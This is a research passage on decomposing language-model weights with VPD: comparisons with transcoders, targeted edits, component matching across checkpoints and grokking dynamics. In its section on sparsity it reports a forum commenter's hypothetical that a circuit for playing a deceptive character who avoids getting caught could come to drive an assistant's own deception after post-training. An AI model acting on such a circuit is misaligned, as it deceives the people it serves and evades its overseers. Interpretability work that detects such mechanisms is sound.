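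The comparison favours VPD, however, because VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train to reproduce the activations of each layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD's lead disappeared. But the transcoders' results now depended heavily on the test. Some had received the original model's activations during training, and others had received activations already altered by the transcoders in earlier layers. The table shows the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders of both kinds:

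| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's increase here is larger than the 0.23 for the whole model in the earlier table, even though this test replaces only the MLPs. The two tables evidently use different setups, so only comparisons within each table are reliable.

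Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained on the final output learn to compensate for each other's errors instead of copying what each MLP does. The transcoders' failures when the test changes support this conclusion. The researchers also consider VPD's higher loss in the matched tests an expected result of being faithful to the original computation. That is harder to check, because a method that was merely less accurate would also have higher loss. VPD's stability also comes partly from its training, which masks random subsets of matrices and so covers situations similar to both tests.

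To compare how easy VPD's subcomponents and transcoder features are to understand, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a subcomponent or feature was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features and better than those of transcoders trained on the final output, provided the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1. Ignoring them raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

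VPD has a clearer advantage on feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This count uses a different definition of "live" from the one that gave 9,972. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. In a small per-layer transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in a transcoder eight times larger. The corresponding figure for VPD was 2.7%. Some of this gap may arise because VPD subcomponents have fewer close matches across runs in general, since runs with different random seeds agree only partly.

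The stable count of live subcomponents is useful for studying training, because a rise between two checkpoints is unlikely to be caused by the number of subcomponents available, as long as that number is large enough. The researcher would still have to keep the weights of the loss terms fixed, because changing the penalty on importance can alter the count by itself.

### Changing the model through its subcomponents

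If a subcomponent has a specific function, changing it should affect that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons such as ":)". They found six subcomponents in one matrix of the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the write vector of one of the six with the direction that raises the score of the token "o". The model then tended to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

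Bushnaq and colleagues compared this edit with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a low-rank matrix to add to them. A LoRA trained on 947 examples changed the emoticons with less disruption than the hand edit, both to nearby tokens and to other text. One trained on 10 examples disrupted nearby tokens less but other text more. The researchers used the subcomponent's causal importance to find the training examples, so the LoRAs also benefited from the decomposition. They call the emoticon task cherry-picked, because they chose it after noticing that a few subcomponents dealt only with emoticons.

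The edit supports the claim that this subcomponent detects emoticons. It is weaker evidence of what the subcomponent originally contributed, because the researchers overwrote its write vector.

A 2026 hackathon project at Goodfire used the same model and decomposition to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. It began with 16 subcomponents that seemed related to German and trained only a scaling factor for each. A language model had labeled most of them as responding to foreign languages in general. One label mentioned only German, and scaling just that subcomponent, which is in the last layer's attention, worked better than scaling all 16.

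The goal was to make the model no better at predicting German than a uniform guess over all tokens, while raising its loss on English by less than 0.1. Training the single factor achieved this with about 4 tokens of German text, whereas LoRA needed 32. The author concedes that this is cheating in a sense, because the decomposition and the labels had already used German text. The figure of 4 is therefore the amount of German text needed for one more edit after the decomposition has been done.

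Although the training penalised only damage to English, the single-factor edit left French and Spanish almost untouched, while LoRA damaged both. A LoRA confined to the same matrix also damaged them, so the edit's advantage doesn't come just from knowing which matrix to change. The single-factor edit damaged Italian too, and a closer look suggested that the subcomponent also responds to Italian. The project did not include a comparison with an edit based on sparse autoencoder features, so it's unclear how much of the benefit requires decomposing weights.

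The best factor was negative, so the edit reversed the subcomponent's contribution. Reversing a contribution can ruin predictions that the model could still make if that contribution were removed. The result is good evidence that the subcomponent acts selectively on a few languages, but it doesn't show that the model's knowledge of German is stored there. Anyone looking for the training examples that taught the model German would need to consider other subcomponents too.

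### Tests on groups of subcomponents

Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, tested whole groups of subcomponents on the same language model to compare ways of forming the groups. Combining subcomponents that matter at the same positions worked best. In one test, the model had to close the bracket in "The prose insertion is (the internal identifier". Removing the selected groups divided the closing bracket's probability by about 85 million. Switching on only those groups restored 99% of the difference in log-probability between the model with every group off and with every group on.

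Some of the damage to bracket prediction may be damage to the model as a whole. Groups based on gradients had weaker effects on the brackets but also disturbed unrelated text less, by about 6 in KL divergence for one of the two methods. The groups based on joint use must therefore have caused a divergence of at least about 6 on unrelated text, which is severe.

Mayner also tried the groupings on toy models with known mechanisms, including five that VPD had decomposed. Grouping by joint use scored 0.97 on those five, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. This result partly makes up for the lack of recovery scores for VPD, but it covers only the input matrices because the output matrices failed a quality check.

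### Whether transformers are sparse enough

VPD depends on finding components that only some inputs need. In the forum discussion of the paper, a commenter doubted that transformers have enough of these and suggested that the most important circuits are useful on many tokens. For instance, a circuit for playing a deceptive character who tries not to get caught might matter at one token in 10,000 during pretraining. After post-training, which turns a model into an assistant, the circuit could matter much more often if it had come to drive the model's own deception. The commenter allowed that small transformers might still have satisfying sparse explanations.

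In reply, Bushnaq and colleagues pointed out that VPD can find components that matter almost everywhere. In the second layer, one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix together make the model attend to recent tokens. The query subcomponent matters at 96.7% of positions and the key subcomponent at 99.8%. Both are spread over several attention heads, and removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues conceded that VPD would have trouble if a layer had many circuits that were all used at every position. If the circuits were used less often, separating them should lower VPD's training loss, unless they were always used together. It is unknown whether the optimisation would separate them in practice.

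This addresses the worry about frequent use better than the worry about post-training. Suppose two circuits are active on different texts during pretraining, but are active together on every reply the assistant writes. VPD could separate them when run on pretraining text, but nothing in the assistant's replies alone would lead it to do so, even if the weights were identical. Researchers who decompose checkpoints from before and after post-training should therefore use the same mixture of pretraining text and assistant replies for each, so that they don't mistake a change in the text for a change in the model.

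The decomposition uses only 2% of live subcomponents per position, which suggests that this model is fairly sparse, but the loss increases from 2.71 to 2.94. Better optimisation might recover the missing performance with equally few subcomponents, or the missing part might consist of many small contributions that no sparse description can capture. The published results don't settle which is true. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied transformers trained to have few nonzero weights and found that 12 to 31% of the weights could each be given a single short description. This shows that individual weights can be interpretable in specially trained models, but it's only loosely relevant to rank-one pieces of an ordinary model.

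### Replications and larger models

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated VPD's results on a language model, and nobody seems to have completely decomposed a larger one. The German project and Mayner's tests both come from Goodfire or its website and use the original decomposition, so they would share any flaws it has. The original team also decomposed a smaller, two-layer language model trained on simple stories and found its components cleaner, as one might expect from such a narrow range of text.

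bigsnarfdude's partial run on a 13-billion-parameter model covered ten matrices with 128 subcomponents each. In three of the matrices, the average number of subcomponents in use fell from about 60 to between 2 and 5. In a matrix from an early layer it rose from 59 to 93, which bigsnarfdude's blog post presents as a sign that fine-tuning had installed a mechanism requiring many components. A simpler explanation is that VPD could have had too few subcomponents to work with, since some of the matrices measure 5,120 × 13,696 and 128 rank-one subcomponents can account for only a small part of them. The low counts could mean that VPD was reproducing the model's output poorly, since the run stopped early and the KL divergence under attack was still 1.7 at its best.

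## Matching components from one checkpoint to the next

Suppose a researcher decomposes a model at step 10,000 and again at step 20,000, and gets two lists of about 10,000 live subcomponents each. To find out what formed in between, the researcher has to decide which subcomponents in the second list continue one from the first. This is hard because VPD can return different lists even when the weights are identical.

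### One matrix, many splits

The identity matrix is the sum of two rank-one pieces that lie along the axes. It is also the sum of two pieces that lie along the diagonals:

```
[ 1  0 ]     [ 1  0 ]   [ 0  0 ]
[ 0  1 ]  =  [ 0  0 ] + [ 0  1 ]

             [ 0.5  0.5 ]   [  0.5  −0.5 ]
          =  [ 0.5  0.5 ] + [ −0.5   0.5 ]
```

The cosine between two matrices measures how similar they are, regardless of their sizes. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the size of each matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). All four pieces here have size 1, and each axis piece has a cosine of 0.5 with each diagonal piece. Suppose the weights did not change between one checkpoint and the next, but the first decomposition returned the axis pieces and the second returned the diagonal pieces. A researcher who required a cosine above 0.5 for a match would wrongly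 report that two components had disappeared and two new ones had appeared.

Any two perpendicular directions in the plane give another split, so there are infinitely many splits. A split rotated by 10 degrees would do little harm, since the matching pieces would still have a cosine of 0.97, but the matrix doesn't limit how large the rotation can be.

As with A and B earlier, the split VPD should favour depends on the network's inputs. It should favour the axis pieces for inputs of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the diagonal pieces for inputs of (1, 1) and (1, −1), because each input then requires only one piece. If the inputs point in all directions equally, almost every input requires both pieces with either split, so the choice may depend on the random starting values.

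The preferred split can also change because the matrix's inputs change, even if the matrix stays the same. Earlier layers might send (1, 0) and (0, 1) at step 10,000 but (1, 1) and (1, −1) at step 20,000. VPD should then switch from the axis pieces to the diagonal ones. The change happened in the earlier layers, so it would be a mistake to look for training examples that changed this matrix.

### Scoring and pairing

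For rank-one pieces, the cosine takes a simple form because every entry of UVᵀ is an entry of U times an entry of V:

```
cos(UVᵀ, U′V′ᵀ)  =  cos(U, U′) × cos(V, V′)
```

If the write vectors have a cosine of 0.9 and the read vectors 0.8, the pieces have a cosine of 0.72. Comparing only one of the two vectors is more lenient. In the identity example, the write vectors alone have a cosine of 0.71, so with a cutoff of 0.5 every piece would have two matches and the unchanged matrix would seem to contain splits. Bushnaq and colleagues compared only write vectors, with a cutoff of 0.5, in their test for feature splitting.

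Multiplying the two cosines also handles sign flips. Reversing both U and V leaves the piece unchanged, and cosines of −0.9 and −0.8 give the same product, 0.72, as 0.9 and 0.8. If only one cosine is negative, the later piece does roughly the opposite of the earlier one. Cosines don't depend on size, so a piece that grows tenfold without changing direction scores 1, and researchers need to record its size separately.

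The next step is to pair up the pieces. Suppose the earlier checkpoint has pieces A and B, the later one has X and Y, and their cosines are:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.10 |

A greedy method takes the highest cosine first and pairs A with X. That leaves B with Y, whose cosine is so low that a researcher would probably conclude that B disappeared and Y is new. The two cosines total 0.90. Pairing A with Y and B with X gives a total of 1.53 and two good matches. Standard algorithms for the assignment problem find the pairing with the highest total. Pieces of different matrices can't match, so these algorithms can run on one matrix at a time, with at most a few thousand pieces in each assignment.

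An optimal assignment still has to allow components to stay unmatched. Otherwise, it would pair every component that disappeared with an unrelated new one. One-to-one matching also can't represent splits and merges, so those need a separate search.

### Matching by use

A researcher can also match components by running both checkpoints on the same texts and comparing the positions at which each subcomponent has high causal importance. Suppose a subcomponent from one checkpoint matters at 100 positions, a subcomponent from the other matters at 120, and 80 of those positions are the same. At least one of the two matters at 140 positions, so their overlap is 80/140, or about 0.57.

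Comparing components by their use can identify a mechanism that has moved. Suppose training rotates the directions in which a model stores its features by 45 degrees, and the weights that read and write those features rotate with them. The network still computes the same thing, so overlap in use would stay high. But for a component that reads and writes along a rotated direction, the cosines between its old and new read directions and between its old and new write directions both fall to 0.71, and their product falls to 0.5.

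However, high overlap doesn't prove that two components do the same job, since different mechanisms often work on the same inputs. When Cao and colleagues ran VPD on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, the average pair of components shared 0.44 of their tokens, so overlap would barely have distinguished one component from the others. VPD worked badly in this run, with its components doing no better than chance in an odd-one-out test. Components from Cao and colleagues' own method had an average overlap of 0.03 on the same matrix, which would make matching by use far more informative.

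A subcomponent can also have similar weights at both checkpoints but be used differently. Earlier layers may now activate it on other inputs, or another part of the network may have learned to do the same job, so that the output no longer depends on it. The difference may also come from the predictor networks, since each VPD run trains its own, and two of them may give different results for which of several redundant subcomponents is used.

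Matching components only when both their weights and their use are similar should give few false matches, but it would miss mechanisms whose weights rotate between checkpoints. For a study of training examples, I would treat such a mechanism as the same one if its use and function still match, and count the rotation as a change in its weights.

### How much two runs disagree on the same weights

Before attributing a difference between checkpoints to training, a researcher needs to know how much repeated decompositions of the same checkpoint differ. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this by running VPD with different random seeds. For each vector or piece in one run, they found the one in the other run with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these highest similarities. They did the same for transcoders.

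| Objects compared | Average best cosine |
|---|---|
| VPD write vectors | 0.48 |
| VPD read vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD rank-one pieces | 0.28 |
| VPD pieces grouped into components | 0.32 |
| VPD rank-one pieces before training | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 |

VPD clearly finds some of the same structure each time, since 0.28 is far above 0.01. But a cosine of 0.28 is still low, equivalent to turning both a piece's read vector and its write vector by 58 degrees. Because the measurement gives 0.28 even when nothing has changed, an average best match of 0.25 between step 10,000 and step 20,000 would not mean that training had replaced almost everything.

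The same average could arise if a quarter of the components recur almost exactly and the rest hardly at all, or if most of them recur loosely. The first case would be much better for studying training, because researchers could run the decomposition with several seeds at each checkpoint and study only the components that appear in every run. The share of components kept would indicate how much of the model the study covers.

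The noise floor also depends on the matching rule. The averages above let several pieces share the same best match, so one-to-one assignment would give an equal or lower average. A study that uses one-to-one assignment between checkpoints must therefore also use it between seeds.

Much of the inconsistency may come from training on the model's final output. Transcoders trained that way are about as inconsistent as VPD's vectors, while those trained on each layer's activations are much more consistent. Cao and colleagues found that adding a loss on the output of the matrix being decomposed made VPD's components more interpretable and less redundant. This loss might also make them more consistent, though Bushnaq and colleagues would object that reproducing every activation means reproducing noise that doesn't affect the model's performance.

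They are unsure how far to trust these figures. A neural network may have many equally good decompositions, so two runs could produce different ones that are both right. That would be tolerable in a working description of the finished model, but it is a bigger problem for determining when a component formed, which requires recognising the same component at different training steps.

### Births, deaths, splits and merges

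Once the researcher has a noise floor, they can define the events of interest fairly strictly. They should fix the thresholds for similarity, size and causal importance before looking at the results.

- **Birth:** a component recurs across seeds from some checkpoint onwards, and no run at the checkpoint before contains a match. Its onset is the first checkpoint at which it passes the thresholds for size and causal importance.
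- **Death:** a component recurs across seeds up to some checkpoint, and no run at the next one contains a match.
- **Split:** one earlier component resembles the sum of two or more later ones better than it resembles any of them alone, and they divide its uses between them.
- **Merge:** the same as a split, with earlier and later exchanged.

In each case, the change has to be larger or more frequent between checkpoints than between seeds. If 60% of components have no match between two seeds and 65% have none between two checkpoints, only the extra 5 percentage points are evidence of births.

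The merged piece for French and code from the earlier example, which reads (1, 1), could be replaced at the next checkpoint by the two separate pieces, which read (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each new piece has a cosine of 0.71 with the old one, but their sum equals it exactly. This counts as a split if their uses also divide up the old piece's uses. The split may still not reflect a change made by training, because VPD's penalty on frequent use can determine whether two mechanisms share a piece. If some seeds also split the piece at the earlier checkpoint, there is no training event to explain.

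The identity example needs a further check, since it replaces two pieces with two others. Comparing sums of small groups would reveal that the two pairs are equal. There is also a test that requires no matching. For a supposedly new piece with write direction u and read direction v, both scaled to length 1, calculate:

```
change along the piece  =  uᵀ (W_later − W_earlier) v
```

In the identity example, this is 0 for both diagonal pieces, so the supposed births come from splitting the same weights differently. In a real network, a result near 0 could also mean that a new piece grew while others along the same direction shrank. A large result means that the weights changed in that direction, but not necessarily that a new mechanism formed.

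### Four ways to decompose a series of checkpoints

The amount of matching required depends on how researchers produce the decompositions. The table compares four designs for a series of 32 checkpoints:

| Design | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decompositions | 32 full runs, which can run in parallel | Exaggerates change |
| Each run starts from its neighbour | One full run, then 31 shorter ones in sequence | Exaggerates continuity |
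| One joint dictionary | One very large run, with cost proportional to the number of checkpoints | Can treat different components as one |
| Weight differences only | 31 runs, probably smaller | Misses changes of role and blurs replacements |

Separate decompositions make the fewest assumptions, but they take a lot of compute. At 13 billion tokens per run, 32 runs on the 67-million-weight model would process about 420 billion tokens, roughly eight times as many as the model was trained on. Using three seeds per checkpoint would triple that. The targeted method of Vigouroux and Sharkey could make this practical for a narrow question. If each run took 7% of the compute of a full one, as in their test on CSS, 96 runs would take about as much compute as seven full decompositions.

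Starting each run from the neighbouring checkpoint's result removes most of the need for matching, since each subcomponent keeps its number. The Delta-component initially holds the weight difference between the checkpoints plus the remainder from the previous run, and training then has to move the difference into the subcomponents. The 67-million-weight model has almost 29,000 idle subcomponents that could take up new mechanisms, but VPD might instead spread a new mechanism over the existing ones. Running the series forwards and backwards would show which onsets depend on the direction, and runs from scratch at a few checkpoints would help reveal what the inherited runs missed.

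Decomposing only a weight difference addresses the question about training most directly. One version would leave the earlier weights unmasked and mask only the pieces of the difference. A piece's causal importance would then measure whether undoing that part of the change affects the later model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues mention applying VPD to the weight difference from fine-tuning as future work, and Cao and colleagues also leave a related idea, parameter diffing, to future work.

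Decomposing the difference between two checkpoints' weights works well for a piece that appears or grows. If a piece grows from size 1 to size 1.5, the difference is the same piece at size 0.5. The difference is harder to interpret when a piece changes direction. For example, a piece might read (1, 0) throughout but write (1, 0) at first and (0, 1) later. The difference then reads (1, 0) and writes (−1, 1), which describes neither the old mechanism nor the new one. If the read vector changes as well, the difference generally has rank two and needs two pieces. A mechanism whose weights stay the same while its role changes doesn't appear in the difference.

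bigsnarfdude's unfinished run on a 13-billion-parameter model did not test this design, because it applied VPD to a checkpoint's full weights and not to a difference.

### What joint dictionaries have shown

The joint design has the most evidence behind it, mainly from activations. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that several models or checkpoints share. It takes in their activations on the same token and produces one list of feature strengths. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which turns that list back into the checkpoint's activations:

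```
activation at checkpoint t  ≈  Σ strength of feature i × D(i, t)
```

The decoder vector D(i, t) can change direction and length between checkpoints while the feature keeps the same index i. The training loss penalises active features in proportion to the length of D(i, t), which pushes its length down at checkpoints where the feature isn't needed. The length therefore serves as a measure of how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

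Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from step 0 to step 143,000. To check whether the length of a feature's decoder vector measures its presence at a checkpoint, they trained simple classifiers to use that checkpoint's activations to detect when the feature was active. Classifier error was lower for features with longer decoder vectors, with an average correlation of −0.87. The crosscoders, which share features across checkpoints, also reproduced the activations about as well as separate autoencoders for each checkpoint.

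Most features either existed in the random starting weights and gradually faded, or began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and more context-dependent ones appeared later. Among 100 sampled features, the more complex ones tended to peak later, with a modest correlation of 0.31.

Most of the emergent features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign both that models retain what they learn and that the crosscoder tracks it successfully. The long lifetimes can't establish both, because a method biased towards continuity would also produce them. Their crosscoders are somewhat biased this way, since every checkpoint's decoder starts from the same values.

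The decoder vectors of the emergent features turned sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. Comparing weights by cosine similarity might therefore give almost no matches across that point. But a feature that only begins to form around step 1,000 has a very short decoder vector before then, and its direction may be mostly noise. The vectors turned more slowly after step 1,000, so matching by weights may work better there.

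Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared two or three checkpoints at a time in models with about a billion weights to find when each feature mattered for grammar. They estimated how much removing a feature at each checkpoint would change the model's preference for the correct verb form, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. If the effect is 0.1 at the first checkpoint and 0.3 at the second, the second checkpoint's share is 0.75.

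In Pythia-1B, a feature for "man" had shares of 0.52 after 1 billion tokens of training, 0.01 after 4 billion and 0.46 after 286 billion. Its use on these tasks nearly stopped and then resumed, but the feature may well have been present throughout. Features with this pattern were rare and usually hard to interpret. More often, the important features changed from detectors of particular word fragments to detectors of grammatical categories. This change continued after accuracy had levelled off, so the accuracy curve alone would not have shown it.

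Bayazit and colleagues describe single-language features in the multilingual model BLOOM merging into features that serve several languages. Under the definition above, features merge only if the later feature combines the earlier ones. Their evidence is that single-language features lose importance while shared ones gain it, which would also happen if new features replaced the old ones.

Comparing two checkpoints at the middle layer alone took them about 6 hours on one A100 processor, and comparing three took about 12. Ge and colleagues likewise report that memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. A joint version of VPD would need much more computation, because each training step also requires masked runs of the models.

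*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has the closest existing method for weights. It applies a joint dictionary to the unembedding, the matrix that turns a model's last activation into a score for each token, at 32 checkpoints of four models. The matrix has one row per token, so the rows line up across checkpoints without any matching. Each feature is in effect a rank-one piece that reads one direction of the activation and affects the scores of only a limited set of tokens, whereas a VPD subcomponent is sparse in the sense that it is needed on only a few inputs.

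The choice of checkpoints can greatly affect the results. In He and colleagues' main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed, but only 0.02% did so when they fitted the dictionary from step 256 onwards. The date of the main reorganisation varied much less. It fell between steps 512 and about 1,600 in 20 of the 21 dictionaries they fitted to Pythia models, and in the adjacent window in the other. So a joint dictionary may date a broad change reliably even when the histories of individual features depend on the setup.

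*Mode Dynamics* has a similar limitation. Its joint factorisation of the updates depends on which checkpoints the researcher includes, and directions that account for equal amounts of movement can be rotated into one another without changing the fit, as in the identity example. Its directions are also fixed, so it would have to describe a mechanism whose direction changes during training as a changing mixture of several fixed directions.

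Other experiments by He and colleagues reveal a problem with dating components by causal importance. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a simple classifier could almost always identify from the last activation whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. The model still chose between the matching verb forms at chance level, because the unembedding had not yet learned to use that information. VPD measures importance by the effect on the output, so at that step it could give a causal importance of 0 to components that already computed the subject's number. Recording when a component reaches a certain size, separately from when it becomes important, would keep researchers from looking for its training examples in the wrong part of the run.

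## Following components through a known learning transition

Once matching has linked a component across a series of checkpoints, researchers can plot how it develops. A sensible first test is a learning transition whose mechanism they already understand, such as modular addition or induction heads, because they can check the curves against a known answer. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run APD, SPD or VPD on a series of checkpoints from any training run.

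### Three curves for each component

The first curve is the component's size, which for a subcomponent UVᵀ is the length of U times the length of V. Piece A from the earlier example writes (2, 1) and reads (1, 1), so its size is √5 × √2, or about 3.2. The second curve is the share of positions where the component's causal importance exceeds some threshold, such as 0.1. The third is the increase in loss when the researcher removes the component, measured on the same texts at every checkpoint.

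A component's size alone is a poor guide to what it does. In *Mode Dynamics*, Honarvar ranked the directions in which Pythia-70M's weights moved during training. The five directions that moved most accounted for 13% of the variation in how the model's token scores changed on test texts, while the five with the largest effect on the output accounted for 73%. A component's causal importance can also differ from the effect of removing it, as in the earlier case of two redundant subcomponents.

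| Pattern | Size | Share of inputs | Loss increase when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual growth | Rises over many checkpoints | Steady, or rises slowly | Rises along with size |
| Sudden onset | Near zero, then jumps | Jumps at about the same time | Jumps at about the same time |
| Replacement | The new component grows, and the old one may or may not shrink | Moves from the old component to the new one | Falls to zero or below for the old component, rises for the new one |

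Replacement does happen in language models, at least among attention heads. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) tracks how three heads in the same layer contribute to one task during pretraining. One head contributes early, a second is prominent at step 3,000, and a third still helps at the final checkpoint, step 143,000. By step 32,000, removing either of the first two improves the model's score. Someone who examined only the final model might conclude that those two heads had never helped. The number of parts needed to recover 80% of the score also fell, from 24 at step 1,000 to 13 at the end.

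A component can grow gradually and still seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a behaviour needs two components in sequence, and its strength is the product of their sizes. If both sizes rise steadily from 0 to 1, the behaviour has only 9% of its final strength when each size reaches 0.3. The effect of removing a component will therefore seem to rise more abruptly across checkpoints than the component's size, and widely spaced checkpoints make both rises look more abrupt than they are.

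Researchers can also get a rough curve of a component's size over training without decomposing every checkpoint. They take the component's directions u and v from the final model and calculate uᵀWv with the weights W from each earlier checkpoint, as in the earlier test for new pieces. This takes little compute, but it assumes that the directions didn't change, and it misses any component that formed and later disappeared.

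### How a small network adds on a circle

In grokking, or delayed generalisation, a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then improves quickly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a one-layer transformer that learns to add two numbers a and b modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, using all the training pairs at every step. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the other pairs rose only after about 10,000 epochs.

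The trained network treats the numbers as angles, much as a clock does with hours. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Since a full turn brings the angle back to where it started, adding angles automatically gives the remainder. The network works in three steps:

```
1. Turn a and b into      cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb)

2. Combine them:          cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
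                          sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. Score each answer c:   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
```

The score in step 3 is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. One frequency would be enough in theory, but some wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 has an angle of 8 × 14/113 = 112/113 of a turn, so it scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five key frequencies, which in this run were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, while the answer that is off by 8 scores 1.4 because it scores lower at the other four frequencies.

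Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. The combined matrix from the MLP's neurons to the answer scores has a rank of about 10, with one cosine and one sine direction for each key frequency. Less than 0.55% of the matrix's size lies outside those ten directions. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow a single frequency. Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss considerably, while keeping only the key frequencies lowered it by 70%.

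### Three phases under one jump in accuracy

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure the network's progress in learning it before accuracy on new pairs improved. They calculated a restricted loss using only the key frequencies in the network's scores, which falls as the algorithm starts to work. They also calculated an excluded loss on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed, which rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm for answers it had previously memorised.

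| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

So the network builds most of the algorithm while its accuracy on new pairs barely changes. That accuracy jumps when the network removes the memorised solution, which had been interfering with the right answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this largely to weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights during training, because the algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

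The two measures look backwards from the final frequencies, so they can't show frequencies that the network tried and dropped. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, an unreviewed release of two similar training runs, fills this gap. It gives the share of the number embeddings that each frequency accounts for, and the "purity" of each frequency's circle, meaning how much of the signal in its plane really oscillates at that frequency. In the modulo-113 run, accuracy on new pairs passed 90% at epoch 10,017, but the four final frequencies formed at quite different times:

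| Frequency | Share at epoch 1,000 | Share at the jump in accuracy | Share at the end | Epoch at which purity passes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 4.7% | 14.4% | 20.2% | 4,100 |
| 21 | 2.8% | 16.8% | 27.2% | 8,400 |
| 44 | 2.2% | 14.3% | 27.1% | 9,600 |
| 26 | 2.4% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 10,300 |

Two other frequencies grew and then shrank. Frequency 6 reached 2.8% by epoch 9,000 and had almost vanished by epoch 15,000. Frequency 25 reached 7% at epoch 12,000, then also shrank. An earlier run with the same settings and random seed kept frequency 6 and ended with five frequencies instead of four. 575-lab attributes this to tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor, amplified over thousands of steps. When a frequency appears, and whether it survives, may therefore differ between runs with the same settings and seed.

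### Would sparse components find the frequencies?

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses different mechanisms for different inputs, or at least uses the same ones to different degrees. Modular addition fits this assumption poorly, because the network needs all its key frequencies on every input pair to distinguish the correct answer from close alternatives. The rest of this subsection is prediction, because nobody seems to have published a sparse decomposition of a grokking run.

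The unembedding, which turns the last activations into answer scores, needs at least ten rank-one pieces to represent five frequencies. As with the identity matrix earlier, many different sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, and requiring sparse use does little to favour pure frequencies. The cosine of frequency 35 lies between −0.1 and 0.1 for 8 of the 113 possible sums, so a piece that reads it contributes little for those sums. An equal mixture of frequencies 35 and 41, scaled to the same average strength, lies in that range for 14 sums. If VPD treats such small contributions as unimportant, it may even slightly favour the mixture.

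Grouping the pieces afterwards wouldn't help, because VPD's clustering merges subcomponents that matter on the same inputs. It would probably produce one component with a rank of about ten that matters on every pair and grows gradually during circuit formation. That component wouldn't show the separate dates in 575-lab's table. SPD produced something similar for the output matrix of the 100-function toy model, where 50 subcomponents were nearly always important.

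The prediction is different for the embedding, which turns each number into activations. The same matrix could be split into ten frequency pieces, all of which would matter for every number, or into 113 pieces that each read one number, only one of which would matter for each number. VPD should be much more likely to find the second split. Each piece would then read the same number throughout training, so the circles would appear as changes in the directions the pieces write, and counting births would miss them.

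The MLP is the best place to look for separate frequencies. A ReLU neuron outputs zero on some inputs, so a component that feeds only that neuron isn't needed for those inputs. Favouring decompositions that use few components per input therefore favours components that each align with a single neuron. Since most neurons follow one frequency, a researcher could group these components by frequency and plot a curve for each group.

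Memorisation should suit the method better. If the network stores each training pair in its own piece, each piece would matter on only one of the 3,830 training pairs, or 0.026% of them. A decomposition at epoch 1,400 should then contain many rarely used pieces, and their number should fall between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. In the removal curves, removing a memorised piece should at first raise the loss on its pair and later hardly affect it, because by then the frequencies also give the right answer. Removing the memorised pieces could lower the loss on new pairs even before accuracy jumps.

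This could fail if the network memorises each pair by combining pieces that it also uses for many other pairs. The decomposition would then have fewer pieces, each used more often, and they would be harder to tell apart from the pieces that implement the algorithm.

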